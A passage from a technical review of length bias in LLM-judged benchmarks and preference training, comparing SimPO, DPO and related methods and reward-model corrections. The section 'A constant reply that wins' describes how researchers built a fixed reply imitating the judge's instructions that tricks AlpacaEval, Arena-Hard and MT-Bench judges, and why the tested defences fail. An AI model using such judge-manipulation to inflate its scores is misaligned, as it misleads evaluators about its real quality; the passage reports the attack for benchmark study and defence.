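Small differences are also less certain than they seem. The error that AlpacaEval reports for a length-controlled win rate, at most 0.26 points in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, only measures how well the regression fits. The sampling error from using 805 instructions is up to 1.9 points for a raw win rate. If two models' errors are independent, the difference between their win rates has an error of up to about 2.7 points. LD-DPO's smallest gain over DPO, 1.9 points, could therefore be due to chance when taken alone, although testing both policies on the same instructions probably reduces the error.

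### A constant reply that wins

Length adjustment assumes that the judge is comparing the two answers. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that this assumption can fail badly. They submitted a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant reply to every instruction. Replies that praised themselves or asked to be chosen won less than 1% of the time. The researchers then wrote a reply that resembled the judge's instructions, which confused the judge about which text to evaluate, and refined it with an automated search on a separate set of questions.

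This reply had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval, while the best real model that the benchmark's maintainers had verified reached 57.5%. It also matched or beat the best verified models on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. Because the reply was short, the length adjustment inflated its AlpacaEval win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%. It also inflated the win rate of an earlier version, made without the automated search, from 59.5% to 76.8%.

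Zheng and colleagues tested two defences. The first kept the judge's exact instructions secret and published only paraphrases. A reply developed on the paraphrases still had a length-controlled win rate of 92.1% under the original instructions, with Llama 3 8B as the judge. The second filtered out text to which a language model assigns low probability. With a threshold loose enough to accept all of the baseline's answers, the filter did not reliably catch the attack. The researchers recommend detectors built for this kind of manipulation but didn't test any.

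As a partial safeguard, AlpacaEval's maintainers run a model themselves before marking its result as verified. They do this only for models in the top five, and a cheat could be harder to spot than the same reply to every prompt. When Zheng and colleagues attached their attack text to real answers from GPT-3.5, win rates rose above 90% with an open model as the judge. The attack is deliberate, unlike the padding that preference training produces, but both change the judge's verdict without improving the answer.

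### Can it still tell current models apart?

The published leaderboard doesn't include current models. *What is AlpacaEval?*, a page by the software vendor Klu, reports that the maintainers last updated the leaderboard on 27 December 2024. The null model is at the top, labeled as adversarial. A fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 has a length-controlled win rate of 76.7%, almost 20 points above GPT-4o.

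Such a small model is unlikely to have been better than GPT-4o in general. Length doesn't explain the Gemma model's win rate of 77.8%, because the length adjustment lowers it by only about one point. The model may have learned to produce something else that the judge likes, or it may be unusually good at this kind of task. AlpacaEval's website warns that most of the benchmark's instructions are simple.

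*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) runs the benchmark on newer models with three judges. It finds that Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B are nearly tied, and that all three judges prefer Qwen3-Next-80B to the larger Qwen3-235B. The smaller Qwen model also won in two checks for length bias, which was a concern because it writes longer answers. One check compared only answers within 25% of the baseline's length, and the other used a logistic regression for each model, much like the method of Dubois and colleagues.

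The report on *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model, uses length-controlled AlpacaEval with GPT-4.1 as the judge, which its developers consider more reliable and about 90% cheaper. They say they don't love the style of answers that score highly, but they still report scores because, as a smaller lab, they benefit from the attention.

*Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same regression adjustment to a test of how well models tailor their answers to a user. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) instead tries to measure the judge's length bias directly, using pairs with known correct choices. The bias is the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. A judge that is right 80% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second would have a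 length bias of 20 points.

*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) includes harder cases, in which the judge must choose between a bare correct answer and a long, well-structured chain of reasoning that reaches a wrong answer. With these tests, evaluators don't have to guess how much of a long answer's advantage is deserved, but the tests work only where someone knows which answer is right. This is easy to establish in mathematics and much harder for the open-ended requests AlpacaEval was meant to cover.

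For very long outputs, judges' errors vary too much across datasets for a single length term to correct. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four recent judges, including Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.6, on six datasets. On three of them, accuracy generally fell as outputs grew longer, fairly consistently across judges. On the other three, the relationship between length and accuracy depended on the task, such as judging creative preferences or medical insight.

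## What does SimPO's length normalization change, and how do the DPO variants compare?

SimPO is a variant of DPO that scores an answer by the average log-probability of its tokens instead of a sum. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, claim that it beats DPO without making answers much longer. Its loss for one preference pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big), \qquad a = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

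where $a_w$ is the average log-probability per token of the preferred answer and $a_l$ that of the rejected one. Unlike DPO's loss, it divides each log-probability by the answer's length, leaves out the reference model and subtracts a fixed margin γ. Without a reference model there is no KL penalty, so β only sets the scale of the scores.

Meng and colleagues dropped the reference model because a policy generates text using only its own probabilities, while DPO trains the ratio of those probabilities to the reference model's. They found that in almost half of the training pairs that a DPO policy's implicit reward ranked correctly, the policy still gave the preferred answer a lower average log-probability than the rejected one.

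### Why average over tokens?

Suppose the preferred answer has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and the policy gives every token a log-probability of −1 (a probability of about 37%). The totals are −200 and −100, so the rejected answer scores higher only because it is shorter. For the preferred answer to score higher without any change to the rejected one, training has to raise the average log-probability of its tokens above −0.5, a probability of about 61%. Training on totals would therefore inflate the probability of long text whenever the longer answer is preferred. With length normalization, both answers start with the same score of −1.

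DPO also sums log-probabilities, but it subtracts the reference model's log-probability, which falls with length too, so both answers start training with an implicit reward of zero. Much of the length problem that SimPO's averaging solves therefore comes from dropping the reference model. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the reference model partly corrects for length.

Averaging log-probabilities over tokens removes one incentive to lengthen answers, but it doesn't penalize length. For example, if a 100-token answer has an average log-probability of −1 per token, adding 100 tokens of predictable closing remarks that average −0.5 raises the answer's average to −0.75, and so raises its implicit reward. This doesn't directly teach the policy to pad, because SimPO never scores the policy's own answers.

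R-DPO penalizes length by giving a pair less weight the longer the preferred answer is than the rejected one. In SimPO, a pair whose answers have the same average log-probability per token gets the same weight however much their lengths differ. If raters usually chose the longer answer, a policy trained with SimPO still learns to write longer ones.

Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, argue that maximizing reward per token is equivalent to maximizing total reward minus a fixed penalty per token. The penalty equals the highest average reward per token that any answer achieves. If that average is positive, as it can be for DPO's log-ratios, the objective subtracts something for each token. SimPO's averages are log-probabilities, which are never positive. If the highest average is −0.5, the equivalent objective adds a bonus of 0.5 per token, which offsets the amount by which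 each extra token lowers the total log-probability.

With the margin γ, the preferred answer needs a larger lead to reach the same loss. Meng and colleagues set β to 2 and γ to 1.6 for one of their models. The preferred answer's average log-probability per token must then be 0.8 higher than the rejected answer's for the expression inside σ to reach zero, which makes its typical token about 2.2 times as probable. When the averages are equal, the pair's gradient weight is σ(1.6) = 0.83, compared with 0.50 without a margin.

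### Removing the normalization

Meng and colleagues tested SimPO on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in two set-ups. In the basic set-up, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on example conversations, then trained it on UltraFeedback. In the chat set-up, they started from the developer's chat model, had it write five answers to each UltraFeedback question, and paired the answers that the reward model PairRM scored highest and lowest.

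The table shows how removing the averaging from SimPO affected the two Mistral models on AlpacaEval 2. Lengths are almost certainly in characters, since the paper's figure for Claude 3 Opus, 1,388, matches the leaderboard's character count.

| Version | Basic: length-controlled win rate | Basic: length | Chat: length-controlled win rate | Chat: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% | 914 | 17.1% | 1,676 |
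| SimPO | 21.5% | 1,868 | 32.1% | 2,193 |
| SimPO without averaging | 11.9% | 2,345 | 19.1% | 2,067 |

Without SimPO's length normalization, the win rate fell by at least 40%, and the researchers found long, repetitive passages in the output. Answers grew by 26% on the base model but shrank by 6% on the chat model. On Arena-Hard, they grew by more than 20% on both models. So normalization usually shortens answers, and it raised the win rate even in the one comparison where it didn't shorten them.

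When SimPO was trained without averaging log-probability over length, the policy scored the preferred answer below the rejected one if the preferred answer was shorter. With averaging, it scored the preferred answer higher whatever the difference in length. On held-out answers, the rank correlation between average log-probability and length was 0.82 without averaging and 0.34 with it, close to its value before preference training. The correlation for DPO was 0.59, but DPO's answers were mostly shorter than SimPO's, so this correlation doesn't predict how much a policy writes.

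This ablation doesn't show that the sum causes DPO's lengthening, because the version without averaging also lacks DPO's reference model. Zhao and colleagues ran a fairer test by adding averaging to DPO and keeping the reference model. They got shorter answers than with ordinary DPO at every β they tried.

Shorter answers weren't always better, though. When Meng and colleagues averaged DPO's reward in the same way, its length-controlled win rate rose from 15.1% to 21.0% on the basic Mistral model, almost matching SimPO, but fell from 26.8% to 21.7% on the chat model. They note that the preferred answers in the basic model's training data strongly tend to be longer, while the preferred and rejected answers in the chat model's data are similar in length. Averaging therefore seems to help DPO mainly when the preferred answers in the training data tend to be longer.

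### Do some methods lengthen answers more than others?

The same paper gives the most direct comparison of DPO variants, because Meng and colleagues trained each one from the same starting models on the same data. Besides SimPO, DPO, R-DPO and IPO, the comparison includes three other methods:

- CPO uses total log-probabilities without a reference model and adds a term for imitating the preferred answers.
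- KTO learns from answers labeled individually as good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs.
- ORPO compares the odds of the two answers, has no reference model, and also adds an imitation term.

This table shows the average length of each policy's answers on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Mistral 7B, basic | Mistral 7B, chat | Llama 3 8B, basic | Llama 3 8B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 914 | 1,676 | 1,082 | 1,920 |
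| DPO | 1,477 | 1,808 | 1,585 | 1,883 |
| IPO | 1,380 | 2,024 | 1,856 | 1,983 |
| CPO | 1,827 | 3,245 | 2,495 | 2,166 |
| KTO | 1,144 | 1,901 | 1,646 | 1,909 |
| ORPO | 1,475 | 2,022 | 1,628 | 1,888 |
| R-DPO | 1,335 | 1,784 | 1,529 | 1,854 |
| SimPO | 1,868 | 2,193 | 1,795 | 1,825 |

The choice of method affects answer length. On the basic Mistral model, KTO lengthened answers by 25% and SimPO by 104%. CPO, which is close to SimPO without the length normalization, produced the longest answers in the other three set-ups and nearly doubled the length of the chat Mistral model's answers. R-DPO's answers were shorter than DPO's in all four set-ups, by 1% to 4% in three and by 10% in the other.

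The starting model and its data matter at least as much. DPO lengthened answers by 62% on the basic Mistral model and 46% on the basic Llama model, but by only 8% on the chat Mistral model, and it slightly shortened the chat Llama model's answers. Every method except CPO kept the chat Llama model's answers within 5% of their starting length, perhaps because Meta had already given that model preference training.

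In one of the paper's examples, two models trained with SimPO were asked what language people in Argentina speak. The base Llama model replied in one sentence that it is Argentine Spanish, while the chat model named the dialect, listed three of its features and added a closing paragraph. Meng and colleagues consider the longer answer better because of its detail and formatting, but someone who only wanted to know the language may disagree.

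Whether a method averages over tokens doesn't predict how long its answers are. Zhao and colleagues show that ORPO's loss also approximately normalizes by length, though ORPO's designers didn't present it that way. ORPO's answers were about as long as DPO's in three set-ups and 12% longer on the chat Mistral model. SimPO's answers were longer than DPO's by 26%, 21% and 13% in three set-ups, and 3% shorter only on the chat Llama model.

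The claim that SimPO doesn't substantially lengthen answers therefore holds for one of the four models. Meng and colleagues acknowledge the 26% figure but add that SimPO's answers were only around 5% longer than DPO's on Arena-Hard. Their table shows that SimPO's answers on that benchmark were 11%, 4% and 25% longer for three of the models and 5% shorter for the chat Llama model.

They consider the win rates stronger evidence that SimPO barely exploits length. The next table gives each policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then its raw win rate, in percent.

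| Method | Mistral 7B, basic | Mistral 7B, chat | Llama 3 8B, basic | Llama 3 8B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 / 6.2 | 17.1 / 14.7 | 6.2 / 4.6 | 26.0 / 25.3 |
| DPO | 15.1 / 12.5 | 26.8 / 24.9 | 18.2 / 15.5 | 40.3 / 37.9 |
| IPO | 11.8 / 9.4 | 20.3 / 20.3 | 14.4 / 14.2 | 35.6 / 35.6 |
| CPO | 9.8 / 8.9 | 23.8 / 28.8 | 12.3 / 13.7 | 28.9 / 32.2 |
| KTO | 13.1 / 9.1 | 24.5 / 23.6 | 14.2 / 12.4 | 33.1 / 31.8 |
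| ORPO | 14.7 / 12.2 | 24.5 / 24.9 | 12.2 / 10.6 | 28.5 / 27.4 |
| R-DPO | 17.4 / 12.8 | 27.3 / 24.5 | 17.6 / 14.4 | 41.1 / 37.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 / 20.8 | 32.1 / 34.8 | 22.0 / 20.3 | 44.7 / 40.5 |

(For CPO on the basic Llama model, the paper prints a different pair of win rates, 10.8 and 8.1, in another table. The pair above is the one it lists next to the answer length.)

SimPO's length-controlled win rate is higher than its raw win rate in three set-ups and lower in the fourth, the chat Mistral model. Meng and colleagues describe it as consistently higher and take this as a sign of minimal length exploitation. The gap between the two rates is a poor test of exploitation, because the adjustment compares a policy's answers with the benchmark's baseline, not with the answers the policy wrote before training. SimPO's answers were shorter than the baseline's average of 2,049 characters in the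 three set-ups where the adjustment helped, and longer in the fourth. A policy could double the length of its answers, as SimPO did on the basic Mistral model, and still gain from the adjustment.

In the three set-ups where SimPO wrote longer answers than DPO, controlling for length shrinks its win-rate lead over DPO from 8.3 points to 6.4, from 9.9 to 5.3 and from 4.8 to 3.8. Between a fifth and a half of its raw lead in those set-ups was associated with longer answers. On the chat Llama model, where SimPO wrote slightly less, controlling for length widens the lead from 2.6 points to 4.4. SimPO still leads in all four set-ups, so length alone doesn't explain its results, at least as far as the regression corrects for it.

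Changing the reward model that labels the pairs also affected answer length. Meng and colleagues later repeated the chat Llama experiment with labels from ArmoRM, a stronger reward model. DPO's answers grew from 1,883 characters to 2,000, while SimPO's shrank from 1,825 to 1,777. The two methods had the same raw win rate, 47.5%, so SimPO's 5.5-point lead in length-adjusted win rate came entirely from its shorter answers. The researchers also changed β and γ for this run, so the new labels may not explain all of SimPO's change.

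### How much depends on tuning?

SimPO's margin, γ, has to be tuned for each model. Meng and colleagues used 1.6 for base Mistral, 0.3 for chat Mistral, 1.0 for base Llama and 1.4 for chat Llama, then 3 when they switched to ArmoRM's labels. Setting γ to zero lowered the length-controlled win rate from 21.5% to 16.8% on base Mistral, but only from 32.1% to 30.9% on chat Mistral.

As the margin grew, the policies ranked held-out pairs more accurately, but their win rate rose and then fell, so developers can't use ranking accuracy to decide when to stop increasing the margin. The researchers tuned every method and reported its best result. For each learning rate, they tried 12 combinations of β and γ for SimPO but only three values of β for DPO, which may have given SimPO a slight advantage. They also tried 12 combinations for R-DPO, and SimPO still beat it in all four set-ups.

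The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had larger side effects. The table shows these effects on the chat Llama model trained with ArmoRM's labels. The mathematics test consists of school word problems, and the knowledge test covers many academic subjects.

| Learning rate | Length-controlled win rate | Mathematics | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
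| 0.0000004 | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| 0.0000005 | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| 0.000001 | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

The SimPO version that Meng and colleagues released, which scored 53.7% compared with DPO's 48.2%, lost 21 points in mathematics. At half the learning rate, SimPO kept nearly all of its mathematical ability but won less often than DPO. However, DPO had also lost mathematical ability. In a separate evaluation of school mathematics, the score fell from 68.7% before preference training to 54.5% after DPO and 55.7% after SimPO. Comparing the two methods at equal mathematical ability would therefore also require a version of DPO trained at a low learning rate.

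Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, showed no such trade-off. Its length-controlled win rate was between 71.0% and 72.4% at three learning rates, and its mathematics score stayed at or above the starting value of 87.4%. Human voters also preferred the version submitted to Chatbot Arena, which ranked 25th, compared with 36th for the original model. Its answers on AlpacaEval 2 were longer, at 1,833 characters compared with 1,571 for the original.

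### What takes the place of the reference model?

DPO follows from PPO's objective, but Meng and colleagues motivated SimPO by how models generate text and didn't derive it in the same way. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, supplied a derivation. They replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how unpredictable the policy's answers are:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \beta\, \mathcal{H}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big] \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

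When the reference model is removed from PPO's objective, the exact solution can be rearranged to give the reward as β log π(*y*|*x*) plus a term that is the same for every answer. Putting that reward into the Bradley-Terry loss gives SimPO without the averaging and the margin. Çağatan and Akgün stress that neither follows from the theory and describe both as practical additions.

The formula also shows why the averaging is needed. It gives any two answers with the same reward the same probability, whatever their length. There are far more possible texts of 200 tokens than of 100, so if reward were unrelated to length, a policy that matched the formula would write mostly long answers. The reference model prevents this in DPO's solution by giving any particular long text a very low probability.

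Çağatan and Akgün then tested whether the entropy bonus could replace the KL penalty in online training, where the policy samples answers and a reward model scores them. They used a simpler relative of PPO to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR summaries. Because each extra token adds to the entropy bonus, they divided it by the number of tokens.

Training with the KL penalty was stable at a learning rate of 0.000001. With the entropy bonus, all three models over-optimized at that rate, whatever the weight of the bonus. At a tenth of that rate, the 1-billion-parameter model improved, but it did about as well without the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its starting point with any of six weights, even at a twentieth of the original rate. The entropy bonus increased in the runs that failed and decreased in the stable ones.

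The researchers explain this by noting that the KL penalty pulls a drifting policy back, while the entropy bonus does not, because it rises as the policy's answers become less probable. They ran each configuration only once and limited summaries to 53 tokens, so the runs show over-optimization but give little evidence about length.

They also trained the 1-billion-parameter model with SimPO itself. At the learning rate that suits DPO, the model over-optimized with every margin, and larger margins made this worse. It did much better at a fifth of that rate. SimPO therefore seems to need a low learning rate partly because it has no reference model to constrain the policy.

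SimPO's margin may partly replace the reference model. DPO's loss can be rewritten as a comparison of the policy's own log-probabilities for the two answers, with a margin that the reference model sets separately for each pair. Zhao and colleagues found that adding a fixed margin to DPO didn't help, and concluded that SimPO's margin should be seen as a substitute for the reference model. Çağatan and Akgün measured the reference model's margins while training Pythia with DPO and found them within a narrow range, which is consistent with that conclusion.

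Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, developed the idea into a method called RMiPO, which computes a margin for each pair without a reference model. It first measures how much more probable the question makes each answer, log π(*y*|*x*) − log π(*y*). If Δ is the preferred answer's lead on this measure, the margin is

$$\gamma = \gamma_{\min} + (\gamma_{\max} - \gamma_{\min})\, e^{-\max(0,\,\Delta)}$$

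With limits of 0.5 and 1.5, for example, the margin is 1.5 for a pair with no lead and 0.55 for a pair with a lead of 3, so the policy learns most from pairs it can't yet tell apart.

RMiPO's length-controlled win rates in the same four set-ups were 22.3%, 38.1%, 25.2% and 49.1%, 0.8 to 6.0 points above SimPO's. SimPER, another recent method that needs no tuning, was within 0.6 points of RMiPO each time. The scores for DPO and SimPO exactly match those that Meng and colleagues published, so they probably aren't an independent replication.

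The main version of RMiPO still averages log-probabilities over tokens. Liao and colleagues report that the method still improves performance without averaging. If so, a margin that adapts to each pair can prevent much of the damage that removing averaging did to SimPO. But win rates don't show whether the policies write longer answers without averaging, and the main results don't include answer lengths.

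### Do the gains persist on newer models?

SimPO's lead over DPO is less clear outside the original four set-ups. On Gemma 2 9B, SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 72.4% against DPO's 67.8%, but the two nearly tied on Arena-Hard, at 59.1% and 58.9%. RMiPO's 2026 tests still use Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

*MDPO* (Lin, 2025) compared the methods on mathematics with Qwen2-7B-Instruct. On school word problems, the model solved 81.7% before preference training, 81.9% after DPO and 82.1% after SimPO. On harder competition-style problems, the scores were 54.2%, 54.6% and 54.9%. The gap between DPO and SimPO on the word problems is about three questions out of 1,319. These tests count correct answers, so a policy can't raise its score by pleasing a judge, but they leave out the open-ended writing on which SimPO did best.

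Developers use SimPO's loss on more recent reasoning models, sometimes to shorten their output. In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. These models often find a promising approach to a problem and then abandon it. In each such case, the researchers had the model continue with the approach until it reached an answer. If the answer was correct, they marked this continuation as preferred and the original one as rejected.

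After training with a loss of the same form as SimPO's, the models used 19% to 35% fewer tokens on average, and their accuracy rose by 1.9 to 4.0 percentage points. The comparison doesn't include DPO, so it can't show that length normalization caused these changes. The same loss doubled the length of the basic Mistral model's answers, but it shortened the output here, where the preferred text was the one that stopped digressing.

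## Can a reward model be made indifferent to length?

R-DPO and SimPO change what the policy learns from the preference pairs. Developers who have a separate reward model can correct its length bias instead, then use the corrected scores in PPO, to choose the best of several samples or to relabel the pairs for DPO, without changing the training algorithm.

Researchers have tried to correct length bias at four points: the preference pairs, the design of the reward model, the scores it produces, and its internal state. Most of these corrections weaken the link between score and length on the data used to fit them. There is much less evidence that the corrected model picks better answers, and some corrections make it prefer short ones.

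### Changing the preference pairs

One remedy is to train on pairs in which length doesn't predict the winner. When Singhal and colleagues balanced their datasets this way and trained new reward models, accuracy on WebGPT fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing and worse than the 55.7% from always picking the longer answer.

Balancing the RLCD data lowered the correlation between score and length only from 0.67 to 0.62. This stops length from predicting the label, but it doesn't remove the features that tend to come with length. The worse answers in RLCD came from a model told to be unhelpful, so they are probably less detailed as well as shorter. A reward model that scores detailed answers higher will still score longer answers higher on average, and the correlation doesn't measure how much of that difference reflects better answers.

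Kim and colleagues, who presented a causal method at the AAAI conference in 2026, add pairs to the data whose answers differ only in length or only in content. The 60-word and 200-word answers about leap years would make a pair of the first kind. Two 60-word answers, one of which wrongly calls 1900 a leap year, would make a pair of the second. Ordinary pairs vary length and content together, so a reward model cannot separate them. The new pairs are hard to write because it is difficult to lengthen a useful answer without adding or diluting anything.

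Training several reward models on the same pairs and combining their scores is a more general defence, but the models will share any bias that comes from the data. In 2024, Eisenstein and colleagues found that such ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models without eliminating it.

### Giving length its own part of the model

Shen and colleagues, who treat length as a confounder, train two scorers together. The main scorer is supposed to learn what raters want, and the second is supposed to learn only the length bias. Their technique, called a product of experts, multiplies the two scorers' probabilities, which amounts to adding their score differences:

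$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big((r_A - r_B) + (s_A - s_B)\big)$$

Here *r* is the main score and *s* the length expert's score. Developers then use only *r* to train the policy.

The length expert's score has the same effect as R-DPO's length term, so the main scorer learns most from the choices that length doesn't explain. But developers set the strength of R-DPO's term by hand, while the length expert learns from the data.

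The length expert may also learn about content, which the main scorer then fails to learn. Shen and colleagues try to prevent this by perturbing the length expert's input so that the text's meaning is harder to extract.

ODIN (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses one model with two output heads, one for quality and one for length. Training penalizes correlation between the quality head's scores and length, and developers then train the policy on the quality head alone. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) object that this treats the relation between length and reward as linear. A score that rises up to 150 tokens and then falls could have zero correlation with length and still depend heavily on it.

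Separating out length can also remove useful information. Bu and colleagues tested length balancing and a two-headed model in 2025, and Lamparth and colleagues summarize the results. Both methods reduced the correlation with length, but lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on questions, like the one about the flat tyre, for which raters favoured the longer answer.

Bu and colleagues' own method, ALBM, is meant to avoid this. It adds a component that adjusts the weights in the reward to suit each question, so that length can count when someone asks for repair instructions but not when they ask about leap years. This comes closer than the other methods to the question-by-question judgement that the tyre example requires. But if the component learns from the same raters' choices, it may not distinguish questions that need long answers from questions where raters just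 prefer them.

### Subtracting a curve from the scores

A developer who can't retrain the reward model can still adjust its scores. Huang and colleagues published such a calibration in 2025. They collect scores for many answers, estimate the average score at each length, and subtract it:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \gamma\, f(|y|)$$

The curve *f* comes from local regression, which fits a separate line around each length using only answers of similar length. Setting γ to 1 subtracts the whole curve.

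The subtraction is justified only if answers of different lengths are equally good on average. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Huang and colleagues included γ so that users could adjust the strength of the subtraction where this assumption fails, and they found that a value of about 1.4 worked best on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.

Zhao and colleagues also fit a curve, but they use it to retrain the reward model. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

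1. They train an ordinary reward model and let it acquire a length bias.
2. They train a small network that receives only an answer's length and learns to produce numbers that correlate as strongly as possible with the reward model's scores.
3. They continue training the reward model with its usual loss plus a penalty on the correlation between its scores and the small network's output. The reward model and the small network take turns, switching every eight steps, so that the curve keeps up as the bias changes.

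For answers shorter than about 100 tokens, the fitted curve rose almost in a straight line. Beyond that it was much flatter, and in some cases it sloped slightly downward. The simplest correction, a fixed penalty per token, does not fit this shape. Suppose the bias adds one point evenly over the first 100 tokens and nothing after that. A penalty of 0.01 points per token cancels the bias for answers of up to 100 tokens, but it takes three points from a 300-token answer that had gained only one, which creates a bias against long answers.

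The bend at 100 tokens comes from HH, where preferred answers average only about 80 tokens, so it could lie elsewhere in data with longer answers. Zhao and colleagues count Huang and colleagues' calibration among the methods that assume a linear relation between length and reward. But the calibration assumes this only among answers of similar length, so its local lines together can follow a bend. The experiments don't compare the two methods.

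Zhao and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B on 30,000 HH pairs. They tested each one on held-out pairs, used it to pick the best of eight samples, and used it to relabel 8,000 pairs for DPO. The table shows the Qwen results, with average answer lengths in tokens in brackets. The win rates are length-controlled and measured against the fine-tuned model from which training started.

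| Reward model | Accuracy when the preferred answer is longer | Accuracy when it is shorter | Best of eight | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% (148) | 58.6% (254) |
| Fixed length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.2% (144) | 57.7% (227) |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 71.4% (115) | 58.9% (244) |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% (125) | 62.2% (174) |

FiMi-RM narrowed the accuracy gap between the two kinds of pairs from 24 points to 8 on Qwen, and from 33 points to 3 on Gemma. Its overall accuracy on Qwen fell from 70.1% to 69.8%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the test data, where the preferred answer is longer in 58% of the pairs, so relying on length raises a model's accuracy.

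The DPO results also help explain why DPO lengthens answers. Every run used the same training method and stored answers, and only the labels differed. On both Qwen and Gemma, labels from FiMi-RM made the policy's answers about 30% shorter than labels from the uncorrected model did. So at least in these runs, the bias in the labels explains much of the policy's length.

The policies didn't get worse at other tasks. On IFEval, which checks whether answers follow precise instructions, the Qwen policy's score rose from 17.4% to 19.0%, and on MT-Bench from 4.4 to 4.8 out of 10. Both scores are low, so the gains may not carry over to stronger models. Zhao and colleagues also doubt that the ideal correlation is zero, because people often want detailed answers and sometimes ask for them.

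### Removing a direction from the hidden state

Corrections based on a curve need to know how reward changes with length. *One Bias After Another* describes a method that avoids this by editing the reward model's internal state. Just before the output layer, a reward model represents the question and answer as a long list of numbers, the hidden state **h**. The researchers average the hidden states of verbose correct answers, subtract the average for concise correct answers to the same questions, and scale the difference to length one. The result, **p**, is the direction in which verbose answers differ from concise ones. They then remove each answer's component along it:

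$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

If the output layer is linear with weights **w**, the score changes by −(**p**ᵀ**h**)(**w**ᵀ**p**). The second factor is positive in a reward model that favours verbosity and negative in one that penalizes it, so the same operation corrects a bias in either direction. For example, suppose the second factor is −0.5 and the component along **p** is 4 for a verbose answer and 1 for a concise one. The verbose answer gains 2 points and the concise one 0.5, which removes a 1.5-point penalty on the verbose answer.

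To check whether one direction captures the length bias, the researchers trained a classifier to tell verbose answers from concise ones using a reward model's hidden states. With the full hidden state, the classifier scored at least 0.996 on each of four recent reward models, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. After the researchers removed a single direction, the score dropped to 0.51 on the Allen Institute for AI's reward model, but only to 0.77 on the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. The smallest model seems to encode length along several directions.

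The correction slightly lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2, where the average across five reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers report that the corrected models are no worse than the uncorrected ones within a margin of five points, but that margin is generous, since the top five models on the leaderboard were only about five points apart.

Corrections can also shrink the differences between scores. Removing the length direction reduced the average gap between preferred and rejected answers from 2.81 to 2.49 points for the AllenAI model. Choosing the best of several samples depends only on the order of the scores, but in PPO smaller gaps act like a stronger KL penalty. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of scores before and after any correction, since a policy may write shorter answers only because it changed less during training.

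### Recent reward models that mark long answers down

*One Bias After Another* tests its method on the school mathematics answers described earlier. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct answer to a wrong one, before and after the correction, when the correct answer was concise (about 171 words) and when it was verbose (about 477 words).

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
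|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |

The four recent reward models are biased against long answers, the reverse of the bias that made PPO's answers longer in 2023. They often prefer a wrong answer of ordinary length to a correct one with a long explanation. Removing the length direction restored most of the lost accuracy for three of the models. For Skywork Llama 8B, it recovered only about two of the 7.5 points lost, which is not a significant change.

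Once the length direction was removed, the DeBERTa reward model did no better than chance. It had chosen the correct verbose answers almost entirely because of their length.

The developers of the recent models curated their preference pairs to remove the preference for longer answers, and the researchers think this curation sometimes overcorrected, which reversed the bias. This is plausible, because too many pairs in which the shorter answer wins would teach a model to prefer short answers. But the researchers didn't test it by training the same model with and without the curation, and DeBERTa, their comparison without curation, is an older and much weaker model.

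The reversal also doesn't extend to every kind of text. On RewardBench 2, all four recent models still tended to score longer answers higher. Removing the length direction slightly strengthened this tendency. For the AllenAI model, for example, the rank correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.44. The researchers see this as mildly repairing the overcorrection, but it could equally mean that removing a direction fitted on mathematics adds to a preference for length in chat. In the GRPO experiments described earlier, training with a Skywork reward model also doubled the length of Qwen3's chat answers, so a reward model that marks down verbose mathematics can still lead a policy to write long chat answers.

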